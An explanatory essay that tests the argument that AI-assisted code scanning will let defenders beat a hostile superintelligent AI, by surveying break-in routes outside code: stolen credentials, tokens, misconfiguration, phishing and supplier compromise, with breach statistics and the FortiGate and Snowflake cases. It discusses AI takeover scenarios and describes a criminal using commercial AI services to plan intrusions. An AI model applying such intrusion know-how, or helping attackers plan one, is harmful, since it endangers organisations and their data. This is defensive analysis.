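# Ways into computer systems that code scanning does not find, and what they mean for AI defense

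## What does code scanning find, and what argument rests on it?

Code scanning means searching a program's source code, the text that programmers write, for flaws that would let someone misuse the program. Programmers have long done it by eye and with automatic tools. In 2026 AI models became good enough at it to find hundreds of serious flaws in software that experts had already searched thoroughly. Some writers conclude from this kind of progress that if several AI systems of nearly equal strength all look for flaws, and the software's owners fix the flaws these systems find, even a stronger and hostile AI would have trouble getting into the computers that matter. Whether they are right depends on how break-ins happen, and many break-ins don't use a flaw in code.

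### A small company and five ways into it

Tern is an imaginary company with fifteen employees that sells dental practices a website where patients book appointments. Its three programmers wrote the booking program. The program and the patients' records are on servers that Tern rents over the internet from a cloud provider. The programmers manage these servers through the provider's control panel.

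Suppose the booking page shows an appointment to anyone who types its number into the address bar, because a programmer forgot to add a check on who is asking. This is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. The repair, here a few lines of code that add the check, is called a patch. While Tern does not know about the flaw and no patch exists, the flaw is a zero-day, so called because the maker has had zero days to deal with it. This flaw exposes only appointments. A worse one might let a stranger run commands on Tern's web server. The stranger would then have a foothold, an initial access that makes further steps possible, such as copying the database.

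An attacker can still get in even if the programmers have fixed every flaw and the booking program does exactly what they meant it to do.

One programmer uses the same password for the control panel and a cycling forum. Thieves copy the forum's password list and try the password at Tern. The control panel opens, as it should, because the password is correct. A password is a credential, which is anything that proves identity to a system. Other credentials include access keys and session tokens, which a browser keeps after a login so that the user doesn't have to log in again.

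Tern's email requires only a password and allows unlimited guesses, and the office manager's password is the company's name followed by the year. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, would have stopped the guesser and probably the forum thieves. The email software offers MFA, but nobody at Tern switched it on.

A programmer made the storage folder for the nightly backups public to test a download, meaning to leave it that way for only an hour, and forgot to change it back. Anyone who finds the address can now fetch every patient's record. This is a misconfiguration, a setting that leaves correctly written software open to misuse. The storage software has no defect, as it allows public folders because many customers want them.

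Tern also sends appointment reminders through an outside mailing firm, whose program logs in to Tern's database with its own key. A key or account used by a program rather than a person is called a machine identity. The reminders need only names, email addresses and appointment times, but the programmer who created the key gave it full control of the database because that was quicker. Anyone who breaks into the mailing firm can therefore read and delete the dentists' notes. The flaw is in the access rights, the rules that set what each person or program may do once identified. If Tern had followed least privilege, the practice of giving each identity only the rights its work needs, an intruder could read only a list of appointments.

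Finally, someone calls the office manager, claims to work for the cloud provider, warns that the account is about to close, and asks for the six-digit code that just arrived on the manager's phone. The caller already has the password and needs only the code to log in. Gaining access by deceiving or pressuring people is called social engineering, and it can defeat some forms of MFA.

A scan of the booking program, however good, would find nothing in any of these cases. The cases also combine easily. For example, the caller who needed a code also had to get the password, perhaps through one of the other methods.

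### How an AI scans code

Automatic scanning is older than today's AI models. Rule-based tools look for code patterns that often go wrong. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs and waits for a crash, but it reaches some parts of a program more easily than others, according to *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. Human experts had to find the flaws it missed by reasoning through the source code, which is slow. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early attempts to use AI for this reasoning. Models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 read high-risk code and listed suspected flaws, but too many were false for the method to work at scale. Models have since become stronger and can now run the program to test whether the flaws they suspect are real.

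*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, to look for security flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet connection. The model first grades every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that takes in raw data from the internet or handles logins may get a 5. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, starting with the highest-graded files. Each copy works on a different file so that they do not all report the same flaw. The copies are told little more than to find a security vulnerability.

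Each copy of the model reads code, guesses at a flaw and tests the guess. One flaw the model found was in FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. A block that belongs to no slice is marked with the placeholder number 65,535. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice ever had that number, but nothing in the code ruled it out. A reader who notices both facts can guess that a frame with 65,536 slices would make FFmpeg mistake an empty position for a real neighboring block and write outside its allotted memory. The test is to build such a frame and run it through FFmpeg, which crashes. The vulnerability dated from 2010, and every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed it. It was also fairly minor, and Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard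 to turn into a working attack.

If the test fails, the model revises its guess or reports that it found nothing. If the test succeeds, it writes a report with instructions for reproducing the flaw. A fresh copy of the model then reads the report and checks whether the flaw is real and important, which filters out obscure flaws that would affect one user in a million. For the most severe findings, human reviewers check the report before it goes to the software's maintainers. In 198 such checks, the reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model 89% of the time. A thousand runs over OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw.

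The maintainers still have to write a patch, test that it breaks nothing else and release it, and each user has to install it. Firefox is the best large-scale example of this process. Firefox 150, released in April 2026, contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Ordinary behavior, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the high-severity ones. Earlier work with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in all of April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

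One of these 271 vulnerabilities is usually not enough to get into a user's computer. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a compartment with few powers of its own, and an attacker usually has to chain several flaws together to get out. Mozilla assumes that certain kinds of memory error are exploitable and fixes them all, generally without building attacks to learn which would work in practice. Its engineers also saw in their logs that the model had repeatedly tried one way out of the sandbox and failed, because Mozilla had already closed it by changing the browser's design.

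One reason Firefox suits code scanning unusually well is that its source code is public. A model can partly do without the source. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs whose source is secret, and it found flaws in those programs too. But it still needs a copy of the program, and an outsider has no copy of Tern's.

The method also needs a test that shows when something is wrong. For memory errors like FFmpeg's, a tool called AddressSanitizer detects the forbidden access as it happens, which leaves little doubt that the bug is real. When Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found, every one was real. Such a tool would not detect the flaw in Tern's booking page, because the program runs without error while it shows one patient's appointment to another. Recognizing the fault requires knowing that patients should not see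 each other's bookings. Models do find flaws of this sort, including ways around a login, but the test then depends on who should be allowed to do what. The same is true of settings and access rights, since a folder can safely be public if it holds a price list but not if it holds a backup.

People also have to write and release the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code to the Firefox effort, and others sorted reports, tested patches and managed releases. Repairs lagged far behind for the rest of Anthropic's findings. As of early April 2026, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, partly because human reviewers had to check the reports first.

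### Settings and passwords in the repository

Code scanning can catch more problems outside program code than Tern's troubles suggest. Programmers keep source code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. Many firms also keep settings there, in text files that automatic tools use to build the live system. These files specify which servers run, which folders are public, and which program may read which database. Passwords and keys end up in repositories too, usually through carelessness. A scanner can read all of this as easily as it reads code. If Tern had defined its backup folder and the mailing firm's key in such files, a scan could have flagged that a folder full of medical records was public and that a reminder service could delete them.

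However, the repository records the system that somebody meant to build, which can differ from the live one. Tern's programmer made the backup folder public through the control panel, so the file in the repository still lists it as private. When a programmer deletes a key from the current version of a file, the key remains in older versions and keeps working until someone cancels it at the provider, so the text alone does not show whether a key still works. Other weak points were never in the repository, such as the office manager's password, the mailing firm's own security, and what the manager will do when a stranger calls. To learn about those, a defender has to look at the running systems and the people who use them.

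### Buterin's case that defense wins in the end

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, set out the optimistic view in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which AI becomes superhuman by 2027. In the darker of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

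Buterin says those defenses are worth little unless three conditions hold. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack them all and switch them off, it must not control every local police force or other security authority, and it must not talk people out of defending themselves. Because of the first condition, much of the overall argument depends on cybersecurity.

Buterin expects the "endgame" of cybersecurity to favor defense heavily. He argues this partly from a fall in bugs per thousand lines of code in software that uses the best security techniques. The evidence for that trend is thin, since it is a line drawn through figures from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. His main argument is that attackers would find plenty of bugs if they alone had a superintelligent bug-finder, but developers can use such tools too once they are openly available. Developers can run them in the continuous-integration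 pipeline, the automatic checks a change goes through before release, and fix the bugs before an attacker sees the program. Mozilla was planning something close to this in May 2026, with AI scans of every patch as it enters the Firefox code.

Buterin allows two exceptions. Some flaws arise because human intentions are complicated, and the hard part is working out what the program should do. Where security is not critical, companies will probably keep using cheaper programming to write more software or cut budgets, without making the software safer. Buterin argues that neither exception applies to what matters in a takeover, which is whether an attacker can gain root access to, and so fully control, the systems that keep people alive. The claim therefore covers only critical systems, and it could hold even if Tern's booking site kept leaking.

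In addition to scanning, Buterin counts on sandboxing, on reducing the amount of code that everything else has to trust, and on much higher standards for hardware, with verification designed into the manufacture of critical components. Buterin (2026), in *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, develops the idea by dividing a system into a small secure core and insecure edges. The edges run in sandboxes with only the permissions their tasks need, a principle known as least privilege. Buterin has high hopes for formal verification, the use of computer-checked proofs to show that a program has a stated property, but spends several pages of the essay on its failures. Some verified programs broke because their developers had left part of the code unproven or had forgotten to state a property that mattered. Buterin adds that no proof can establish that a program matches what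 people wanted.

Buterin admits to being more optimistic than most experts in the field. He argues that *AI 2027* assumes a hundred million superintelligent copies at work, and that if they cannot produce code without such flaws, superintelligence is much weaker than the scenario supposes. In September 2026 he was still optimistic about the long run and saw the transition as the main problem, according to Crowdfund Insider.

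Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead, so the whole argument depends on near-peer AIs, which are somewhat weaker than the leading system but close enough to do most of the same work. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, doubts that friendly rivals would be close enough.

### The argument in steps

Buterin does not number any premises. Reduced to the part about break-ins, the argument comes to this:

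1. Near-peer AIs find the same flaws in code that the leading AI would find.
2. The people responsible for the software patch those flaws before the leading AI can use them.
3. Footholds come from flaws in code.
4. Therefore the leading AI finds few footholds.

Decent evidence suggests that AI models of similar ability find much the same flaws. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, *Schneier on Security*, cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general release, comparable to Mythos Preview. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller and cheaper models, although a flaw is easier to find after someone else has announced it. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found, but warned that this might change if AI-written code goes beyond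 what humans can understand.

A small lag can still matter. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. But the tests measured how well the models exploit flaws, and a defender only has to find and fix them. Access may be the bigger difficulty for a firm like Tern. Buterin's equilibrium assumes bug-finders "out in the open", whereas Anthropic has security teams apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models (Anthropic, 2026).

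The premise about patching looks weaker, at least for now. According to an essay on Schneier on Security, many systems cannot be patched and many others never are. Finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it. The essay still predicts that AI-assisted defenders will have the advantage in the end. Buterin's restriction to critical systems also supports the premise, because the owners of those systems have the strongest reason to keep them patched.

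The premise under test is the third, that footholds come from flaws in code. Without it, the conclusion would not follow even if near-peers found every flaw and owners patched them all. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, from April 2026, is optimistic about patching and therefore expects attackers to move "up the stack" to social engineering, stolen credentials, and actions that a system permits but its designers never intended. This has largely happened already in Buterin's field, if Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* is right that around 80% of one year's losses began with causes such as compromised keys and social engineering, which no proof about code would have prevented.

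The critical systems Buterin focuses on are still vulnerable to stolen logins. Someone needs root access to maintain them, and an attacker who steals that person's login gets root access too, even if the code has no bugs. Sandboxing and minimal permissions can limit what each login opens, but only if someone sets the access rights correctly and keeps them that way, which is work done outside the code.

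## How many real break-ins begin outside the code?

After a break-in, investigators try to identify the initial access vector, which is how the attacker first got in. In two large collections of their findings covering 2025, about a third of intrusions began with a software vulnerability, and roughly another third began with a working login, a deceived employee or an insider. The rest are hard to classify. In the cloud, where Tern keeps its servers, a much smaller share of intrusions begin with a vulnerability.

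### Verizon's 22,000 breaches

The broader collection is the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) from the telecommunications company Verizon, which pools cases from almost a hundred contributors, including incident response firms, police forces and insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches (confirmed disclosures of data to someone who should not have it) between November 2024 and October 2025. The figures on initial access cover about 20,000 of them, because Verizon leaves out breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their access.

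Attackers began 31% of these breaches by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% the year before. Another 16% began with phishing (deceptive messages), 13% with credential abuse, and 6% with pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange, often by phone.

Credential abuse fell from 22% in the previous year's list, where it ranked first, to 13%, partly because Verizon changed its method. Verizon files each breach under the first action it can determine, and until this edition pretexting was not on the list of possible first actions. Suppose a caller persuades a help desk to reset an employee's password and then logs in with the new one. Verizon would previously have filed that breach under credential abuse, but can now file it under pretexting. Without the new category, credential abuse would have stood at 16%, so the change explains three of the nine percentage points.

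Some of the other six may be due to the growth in exploitation, which shrinks every other share even if thieves use as many stolen passwords as before. If exploitation had grown from 20% to 31% of the total and nothing else had changed, credential abuse would have fallen from 22% to about 19%. This is only a rough estimate, because the sample changed too. Verizon now collects more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns, some of which hit many organizations through a single flaw, and that could account for part of the rise in exploitation.

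Counting only first steps also understates how often attackers use credentials. Credential abuse accounts for 13% of first steps but appears at some stage in 39% of breaches, the highest figure for any route Verizon tracks. Exploitation appears at some stage in 32% of breaches, almost the same as its share of first steps, so it serves mainly as a way in. Cisco Talos (2026), the security research group of the network company Cisco, describes an intruder who used an ordinary security tool to search thousands of the victim's code repositories for passwords and keys. The intruder then used what turned up to enter the victim's cloud storage and copy data. A count of first steps would leave out those keys because the intruder was already inside before using them.

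### Mandiant's investigations, and the cloud

*M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers only cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Attackers used exploits to get in in 32% of the intrusions for which Mandiant could identify a route. Voice phishing, which is deception by phone, was next at 11%. Prior compromise, in which one group of attackers breaks in and passes its foothold to another, accounted for 10%. Stolen credentials accounted for 9%, down from 16% in 2024, and email phishing for 6%.

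The two collections have closely matching figures for exploitation, but it ranked first in Verizon's data for the first time in 19 editions, while it has ranked first in Mandiant's for six years running. This suggests that the change in Verizon's ranking reflects whose cases are in the sample as much as what attackers do.

Cloud intrusions begin very differently, according to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek: voice phishing 23%, third-party compromise 17%, stolen credentials 16%, email phishing 15%, insiders 14% and exploits 6%. Third-party compromise means getting in through another company's access, such as the key that Tern gave its mailing firm. Two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, account for much of the voice phishing, so one year's ranking may depend heavily on a few active gangs. But there is also reason to expect few exploits in the cloud, because the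 provider maintains much of the underlying software, while the customer usually remains responsible for logins and access rights.

| First route into the system | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant's cloud cases, from SecurityWeek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 16% | 6% | 15% |
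| Voice phishing or pretexting | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% |
| Third-party compromise | – | 5% | 17% |
| Prior compromise | – | 10% | – |
| Malicious or hacked website | – | 8% | – |
| Other | – | 13% | – |

Dashes mark routes without a separate figure. The rows match only roughly, since Verizon's pretexting, for example, includes some live exchanges by email.

### Taking away every exploit

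If software owners had fixed every flaw before anyone could exploit it in 2025, 68 out of 100 intrusions Mandiant investigated would still have happened. In the cloud, 94 out of 100 would have.

But not all of those 68 began outside the code. Mandiant counts an intrusion as an exploit only if the flaw has a number in the CVE list, a public catalog of known vulnerabilities. The list is for software that many people use, so a flaw in Tern's own booking program normally wouldn't get a number. Mandiant's "other" category includes SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a search box and a badly written program runs them. Code scanners look for the flaw that allows this. In cases of prior compromise, the category doesn't show how the first attackers got in. An attacker who arrives through a supplier or a hacked website may also have started with a vulnerability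 there.

Without all these uncertain groups, voice phishing, email phishing, stolen credentials and insiders account for 32 of the 100 Mandiant intrusions. So between 32 and 68 of the 100 began outside the code. For the cloud, the same four routes add up to 68, which makes the range 68 to 94. Verizon's figures give a similar lower end for intrusions in general, with 35% for credential abuse, phishing and pretexting combined.

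Even with a perfect count, the subtraction would not predict how many intrusions would remain without the exploits, because attackers who find one route closed can try another. Let *s* be the fraction of the 32 attackers who would get in another way. Then 68 + 32*s* intrusions remain, which is 68 if none of them do, 84 if half do, and 100 if all do.

Nobody has measured *s*, but attackers do switch methods. Email phishing began 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 and only 6% in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of the findings, reports that automated defenses against deceptive email improved and attackers turned to phone calls. Mandiant also redrew its phishing categories for this edition, so relabeling may explain some of the shift. Verizon saw a similar change among intruders who were already inside, as defenders got better at spotting familiar hacking tools. The intruders'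 use of purpose-built remote-control malware fell 27% from a year earlier, while their use of legitimate remote-administration software grew 240%.

The fraction probably varies a great deal with what the attacker wants. In the summer of 2025, criminals exploited a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and operations. That one flaw let them steal documents from many organizations, and in September they sent those organizations extortion emails. Deceiving an employee at each one would have taken far more work, so without the flaw some of the victims would likely have escaped. A spy agency that wants the files of one ministry has much more reason to keep trying until something works, so *s* could be close to 1 for an attacker like that.

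### Old flaws and unknown ones

The 31% and 32% figures for exploitation also combine two kinds of failure. Sometimes no defender knew about the flaw, and a better scanner might have found it first. In other cases, a patch had been available for years but the victim had not installed it, so finding the flaw again would not have helped.

Verizon has evidence that the neglected patches matter. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. Of the 1,526 listed in February 2026, 991 had shown some exploitation activity in the previous twelve months, and attackers were targeting nearly half of those 991 almost every day. Of the flaws targeted that often, 80% were public before 2024. That figure covers flaws under attack, not successful break-ins, so old flaws did not necessarily cause 80% of the exploit cases. Verizon also found that organizations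 had fully patched only 26% of the catalog's vulnerabilities present in their systems.

In Mandiant's cases, by contrast, earlier discovery by a defender's scanner would have had real value. The three vulnerabilities it encountered most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days when attackers first used them. Kutscher estimates that exploitation starts, on average, about seven days before the patch comes out. At least four groups probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released its fix in April 2025, and Mandiant's colleagues at Google tracked six more groups exploiting it afterward. A scanner that found the flaw first could have prevented the early attacks, but stopping the later ones depended on customers installing the patch.

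### Cases the figures leave out

Both collections leave out intrusions whose starting point nobody could determine, and these are unlikely to be a random sample. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) gives the example of BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program that spies install to keep their access to a network. It went unnoticed for 393 days on average. Many organizations delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they have lost the record of the first entry. Mandiant ties one BRICKSTORM campaign to known vulnerabilities, and if that is typical, the missing cases include many exploits. Break-ins that used stolen credentials could be missing too, since a login with the right password looks like normal employee activity. In a discussion of Mandiant's findings, the SANS Institute, a security training organization, raised the possibility that such break-ins are underreported.

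Insecure settings are the largest gap in Verizon's access figures for this question. If a stranger had copied the patient records from Tern's public backup folder, those figures would not include the breach. Verizon would count it as employee error, a category that makes up nearly 9% of all breaches and also includes misaddressed mail and lost laptops. Security researchers usually discover such exposed data, and Verizon does not know how often someone less scrupulous had copied it first.

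Adding up the percentages in Verizon's data can mislead, because one breach can count under several headings. For example, Verizon reports that third parties played a part in 48% of breaches. Much of that overlaps with exploitation, because a flaw in a supplier's software counts as third-party involvement. Adding the 48% to the share for stolen credentials would therefore count many software exploits as break-ins that began outside the code.

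The figures also depend on which victims are counted. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts exploitation at 38% of breaches in manufacturing and 20% in healthcare, though it warns that reporting rules and sample sizes also affect such comparisons. Mandiant's figures cover organizations that call in a specialist firm, most often in technology and finance. A different mix of victims could change the headline figure by several points even if attackers behaved the same way. In an appendix to Verizon's full report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue points out that a breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, someone noticed it, and a report reached one of the contributors. The percentages therefore describe known breaches and do not measure how likely a company is to suffer one.

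The large numbers come mostly from ordinary organizations, which matters for Buterin's argument about critical systems. Verizon recorded almost 800 incidents in mining, oil and gas, and utilities, but considers information about attacks on industrial equipment too sparse for a detailed analysis. A power grid operator may be more careful than an ordinary organization about both patching and guarding logins, and the published shares do not show which difference would be larger.

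### Where exploitation seems to be heading

These statistics give substantial support to optimism about code scanning. Exploitation of software flaws is the most common way in in both general collections, and in Verizon's it has grown by half in a year. If defenders could stop it, attackers who switched would have to use routes that may take more resources per victim. The other routes are individually less common but together at least as common as exploitation, and no comparable single fix exists for them.

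The figures are still hard to reconcile with the premise that attackers get in through flaws in code. By the lowest defensible count, about a third of intrusions begin with a misused login, deception or an insider, and in the cloud about two thirds do. Verizon warns defenders not to treat credential abuse as a smaller problem because it is no longer the most common way in, and SecurityInfoWatch's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports the same warning from outside experts.

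All of this evidence predates the strongest models. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and Mandiant's in December, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that exploitation rose before the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, and attributes the rise to slow patching of known flaws. Kutscher likewise does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

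Newer AI models could raise or lower the share of break-ins that begin with an exploit. They give attackers more flaws to use, and SecurityInfoWatch reports that Verizon already sees AI cutting the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation from months to hours in some cases. Exploitation will probably take a larger share if owners fall further behind on patches. If defenders catch up, the other routes will take a larger share even if attackers use them no more often. For example, if all exploits disappeared and no attackers switched to another route, voice phishing would rise from 11% to 16% of the intrusions in Mandiant's data.

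## How does an attacker get in with a login that works?

The login software worked correctly when it let the forum thieves into Tern's control panel, because the password they entered matched the one on record. A scan of that software could reveal a faulty password check or a way around it, but could not show that strangers had the password.

### How credentials escape

Reused passwords are the simplest case, because attackers can automatically try a stolen list of passwords on thousands of sites. Rules that require long and complicated passwords don't help much, because a complicated password leaks as easily as a simple one. SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) cites Verizon's finding that users are more than four times as likely to have a password that has already leaked as one that is technically weak.

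Attackers also get logins from infostealers, malware that copies the passwords and session tokens saved in a browser and sends them to criminals. SpyCloud, which sells alerts about stolen logins, says it recovered data from 13.2 million infostealer infections in 2025, with an average of 50 credentials in each. About 40% of the infected machines had antivirus or similar protection installed. Many thieves sell what they steal to brokers instead of using it themselves. The brokers resell access to a company's network for around $700, or around $1,300 for an administrator's account.

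Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them within 95 days of it. SpyCloud treats this as a warning signal, but it may be a weak one because leaks are so common. Small organizations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year and larger ones had 20, so many organizations that weren't attacked would also have had a leak in any given three months.

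Programmers also publish keys by mistake. A programmer might paste an access key into a program to test it, then upload the program to a public repository. A key can also leak through a website even if it isn't in the repository. Web developers use tools that pack many scripts into one file for the visitor's browser, and a badly configured tool can copy a private key from the server's settings into that file, where anyone who opens the page can read it.

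Finally, a supplier can lose credentials that its customers entrusted to it, even if those customers handle their own passwords correctly. Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft, and many companies had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reported that between August 8 and 18, 2025, an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to enter those companies' Salesforce accounts and export large amounts of data. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

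### Passwords, tokens, keys and delegated permissions

What a thief can do with a credential, and for how long, depends on its type.

A stolen password works until its owner changes it. A thief with a session token doesn't need the password, because the website treats anyone who presents a copy of the token as the logged-in user. The site decides how long the token lasts, which can be anywhere from minutes at a bank to months at a webmail service. Changing the password may not lock the thief out, because a reset does not by itself end a session that is already open, as SpyCloud points out, so someone has to end the sessions as well.

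An access key is a long string that a program uses to identify itself. Many access keys never expire. The owner can revoke a key in seconds by deleting it at the service that issued it, but every program that relied on the key then stops working until it has a new one. The owner may not know where all those programs are.

An application usually gets permission to use someone's account on another service through a standard called OAuth. Suppose Tern's office manager wants a scheduling app to read the company calendar. The manager logs in to the calendar service and clicks "allow". The app never receives the password. Instead, the service gives it an access token, which often lasts about an hour, and normally a refresh token, which the app can use to get new access tokens for months or until somebody withdraws the permission. A thief who steals the refresh token can often do the same.

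| Credential | How long a stolen copy works | What revoking it takes | Does MFA stop the thief? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password | Until the owner changes it | A new password, at every site where the owner used the old one | Usually |
| Session token | Until it expires or someone ends the session | Ending all open sessions | No, the user has already passed the check |
| Access key | Often indefinitely | Deleting the key and updating every program that uses it | Normally not, since no person is there to give a second proof |
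| Delegated permission | About an hour for an access token, much longer for a refresh token | Withdrawing the permission at the service that granted it | No, the user gave permission after logging in |

MFA therefore protects little beyond the login itself. It is still very valuable, because it makes most leaked passwords useless on their own. But even if a company has MFA on every employee's account, an attacker can steal its data with a token taken from a supplier's database.

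Revoking delegated permissions can also require action by several companies. Wiz's *Compromised Salesloft Drift Tokens Enable Data Theft Across Integrations* (2025) reports that Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the Drift tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's store. Google revoked other tokens that gave access to some customers' email and switched off the email connection. Every customer then had to replace the credentials for any other application it had connected to Drift.

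### Six hundred firewalls and one unskilled attacker

In February 2026, Amazon reported that an attacker had used the most basic of these credentials, with some help from AI, to get into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between January 11 and February 18. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) attributes the campaign to a Russian-speaking individual or small group with low to medium technical skill, probably motivated by money. Amazon could follow the campaign closely because the attacker had left plans, victims' settings and source code unencrypted on a server that anyone could read.

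A FortiGate, made by Fortinet, sits between an organization's network and the internet. It often also runs the VPN, the encrypted connection employees use to reach the network from home. Administrators change its settings through a login page, which the owner can restrict to the internal network. The owners in this case had left the page open to the internet and required only a password. The attacker's tools searched the internet for such pages and tried commonly reused usernames and passwords on each.

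Amazon saw no sign that the attacker exploited any FortiGate vulnerability, so these logins would have worked even on a firewall with flawless code. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) on the login page would have stopped the attacker from getting in with guessed passwords alone.

After logging in, the attacker downloaded the firewall's configuration file, which holds a map of the network, along with administrators' credentials and VPN passwords that can be decrypted. The attacker used scripts written with AI's help to decrypt and sort them. The attacker could then connect through the VPN as an employee would, and ran a tool that listed the machines on the network. Amazon concluded that AI had also helped write this tool, partly because the code's comments only repeated function names and the tool broke on unusual input.

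The attacker next targeted Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds an organization's user accounts. Several servers keep copies of it and regularly request updates from one another. In an attack called DCSync, an intruder with enough access rights imitates one of these servers and requests the password data. The attacker's notes describe this method, and in the cases Amazon confirmed, the attacker obtained the complete credential database. The attacker also targeted backup servers, which store powerful credentials and which a ransomware victim would need in order to recover. Amazon interprets this as preparation for ransomware but does not report that the attacker launched any.

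The attacker used at least two commercial AI services throughout, one to write tools and attack plans and another for help inside particular networks. In one case, the attacker gave the second service a victim's full network layout, including working credentials, and asked for a step-by-step plan to reach further systems.

The attacker did much worse when the next step required a software flaw. The notes record a series of failed attempts to exploit several known vulnerabilities. Owners had installed the patch or closed the port, or the flaw did not affect the version they were running. The attacker could not build custom exploits or work out why one had failed. The notes describe one victim's main systems as "well-protected", with "no vulnerable exploitation vectors". In such cases the attacker usually moved on to an easier target.

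This gives some support to Buterin's optimism, since ordinary patching protected systems that the attacker could already reach from inside the network. But the attacker lacked the skill to write and repair exploits, and Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview showed that AI models improved sharply at this in the following months. A more capable attacker might not have given up at the same point. The figure of 600 refers to devices, some of which belonged to the same organization, and Amazon says only that the attacker took over the Active Directory of "multiple" organizations.

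### What Snowflake changed after 2024

Two years earlier, much the same weakness had exposed the data of far larger companies. Snowflake is a cloud service that companies use to store and analyze large amounts of data. From April 2024, a criminal group logged in to Snowflake customers' accounts, copied what it found and demanded money. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* names the bank Santander and the ticket seller Ticketmaster among the victims.

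According to SecurityWeek, Mandiant traced every case it handled to a customer's stolen credentials and found no sign that the thefts began with a breach of Snowflake. Most of the credentials came from infostealer infections, some dating back to 2020. Some of the infected machines belonged to contractors who also used them for personal activities. About 80% of the accounts had a record of earlier credential exposure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the accounts all lacked MFA, had passwords that were still valid, and had no rule limiting logins to trusted network locations. Fixing any one of these three weaknesses would probably have stopped most of the thefts.

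Snowflake had offered MFA, but its customers could leave it off. The company made MFA the default for accounts created from October 2024 and announced that it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Snowflake's *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* sets out a slower schedule. People using Snowflake's own web interface had to start using MFA between September 2025 and January 2026, and new users from May 2026. The requirement was due to extend to everyone between August and October 2026, more than two years after the thefts.

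One reason for the delay is that many of Snowflake's users are programs. A reporting tool that logs in on a schedule can't approve a prompt on a phone. Keboola's *Action Required*, a notice from a data company whose customers use Snowflake, states that such users cannot use MFA. Snowflake is banning passwords for them, so each customer has to find its old programs and change how they log in. One replacement Snowflake offers is workload identity federation, in which the program proves where it is running and needs no stored secret.

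Attackers meanwhile found a way in that MFA for human users does not cover. In April 2026 thieves broke into Anodot, a supplier whose software connects to its customers' cloud services, and stole authentication tokens. Most of the data thefts that followed targeted Snowflake customers, according to RH-ISAC's *Active Data Theft Campaign Targeting Snowflake Customers* (2026). Snowflake said that few customers were affected and that its own systems had no vulnerability or compromise, much as it had in 2024. The new login rules probably made the old attack much harder, but they did not protect tokens held by customers' suppliers.

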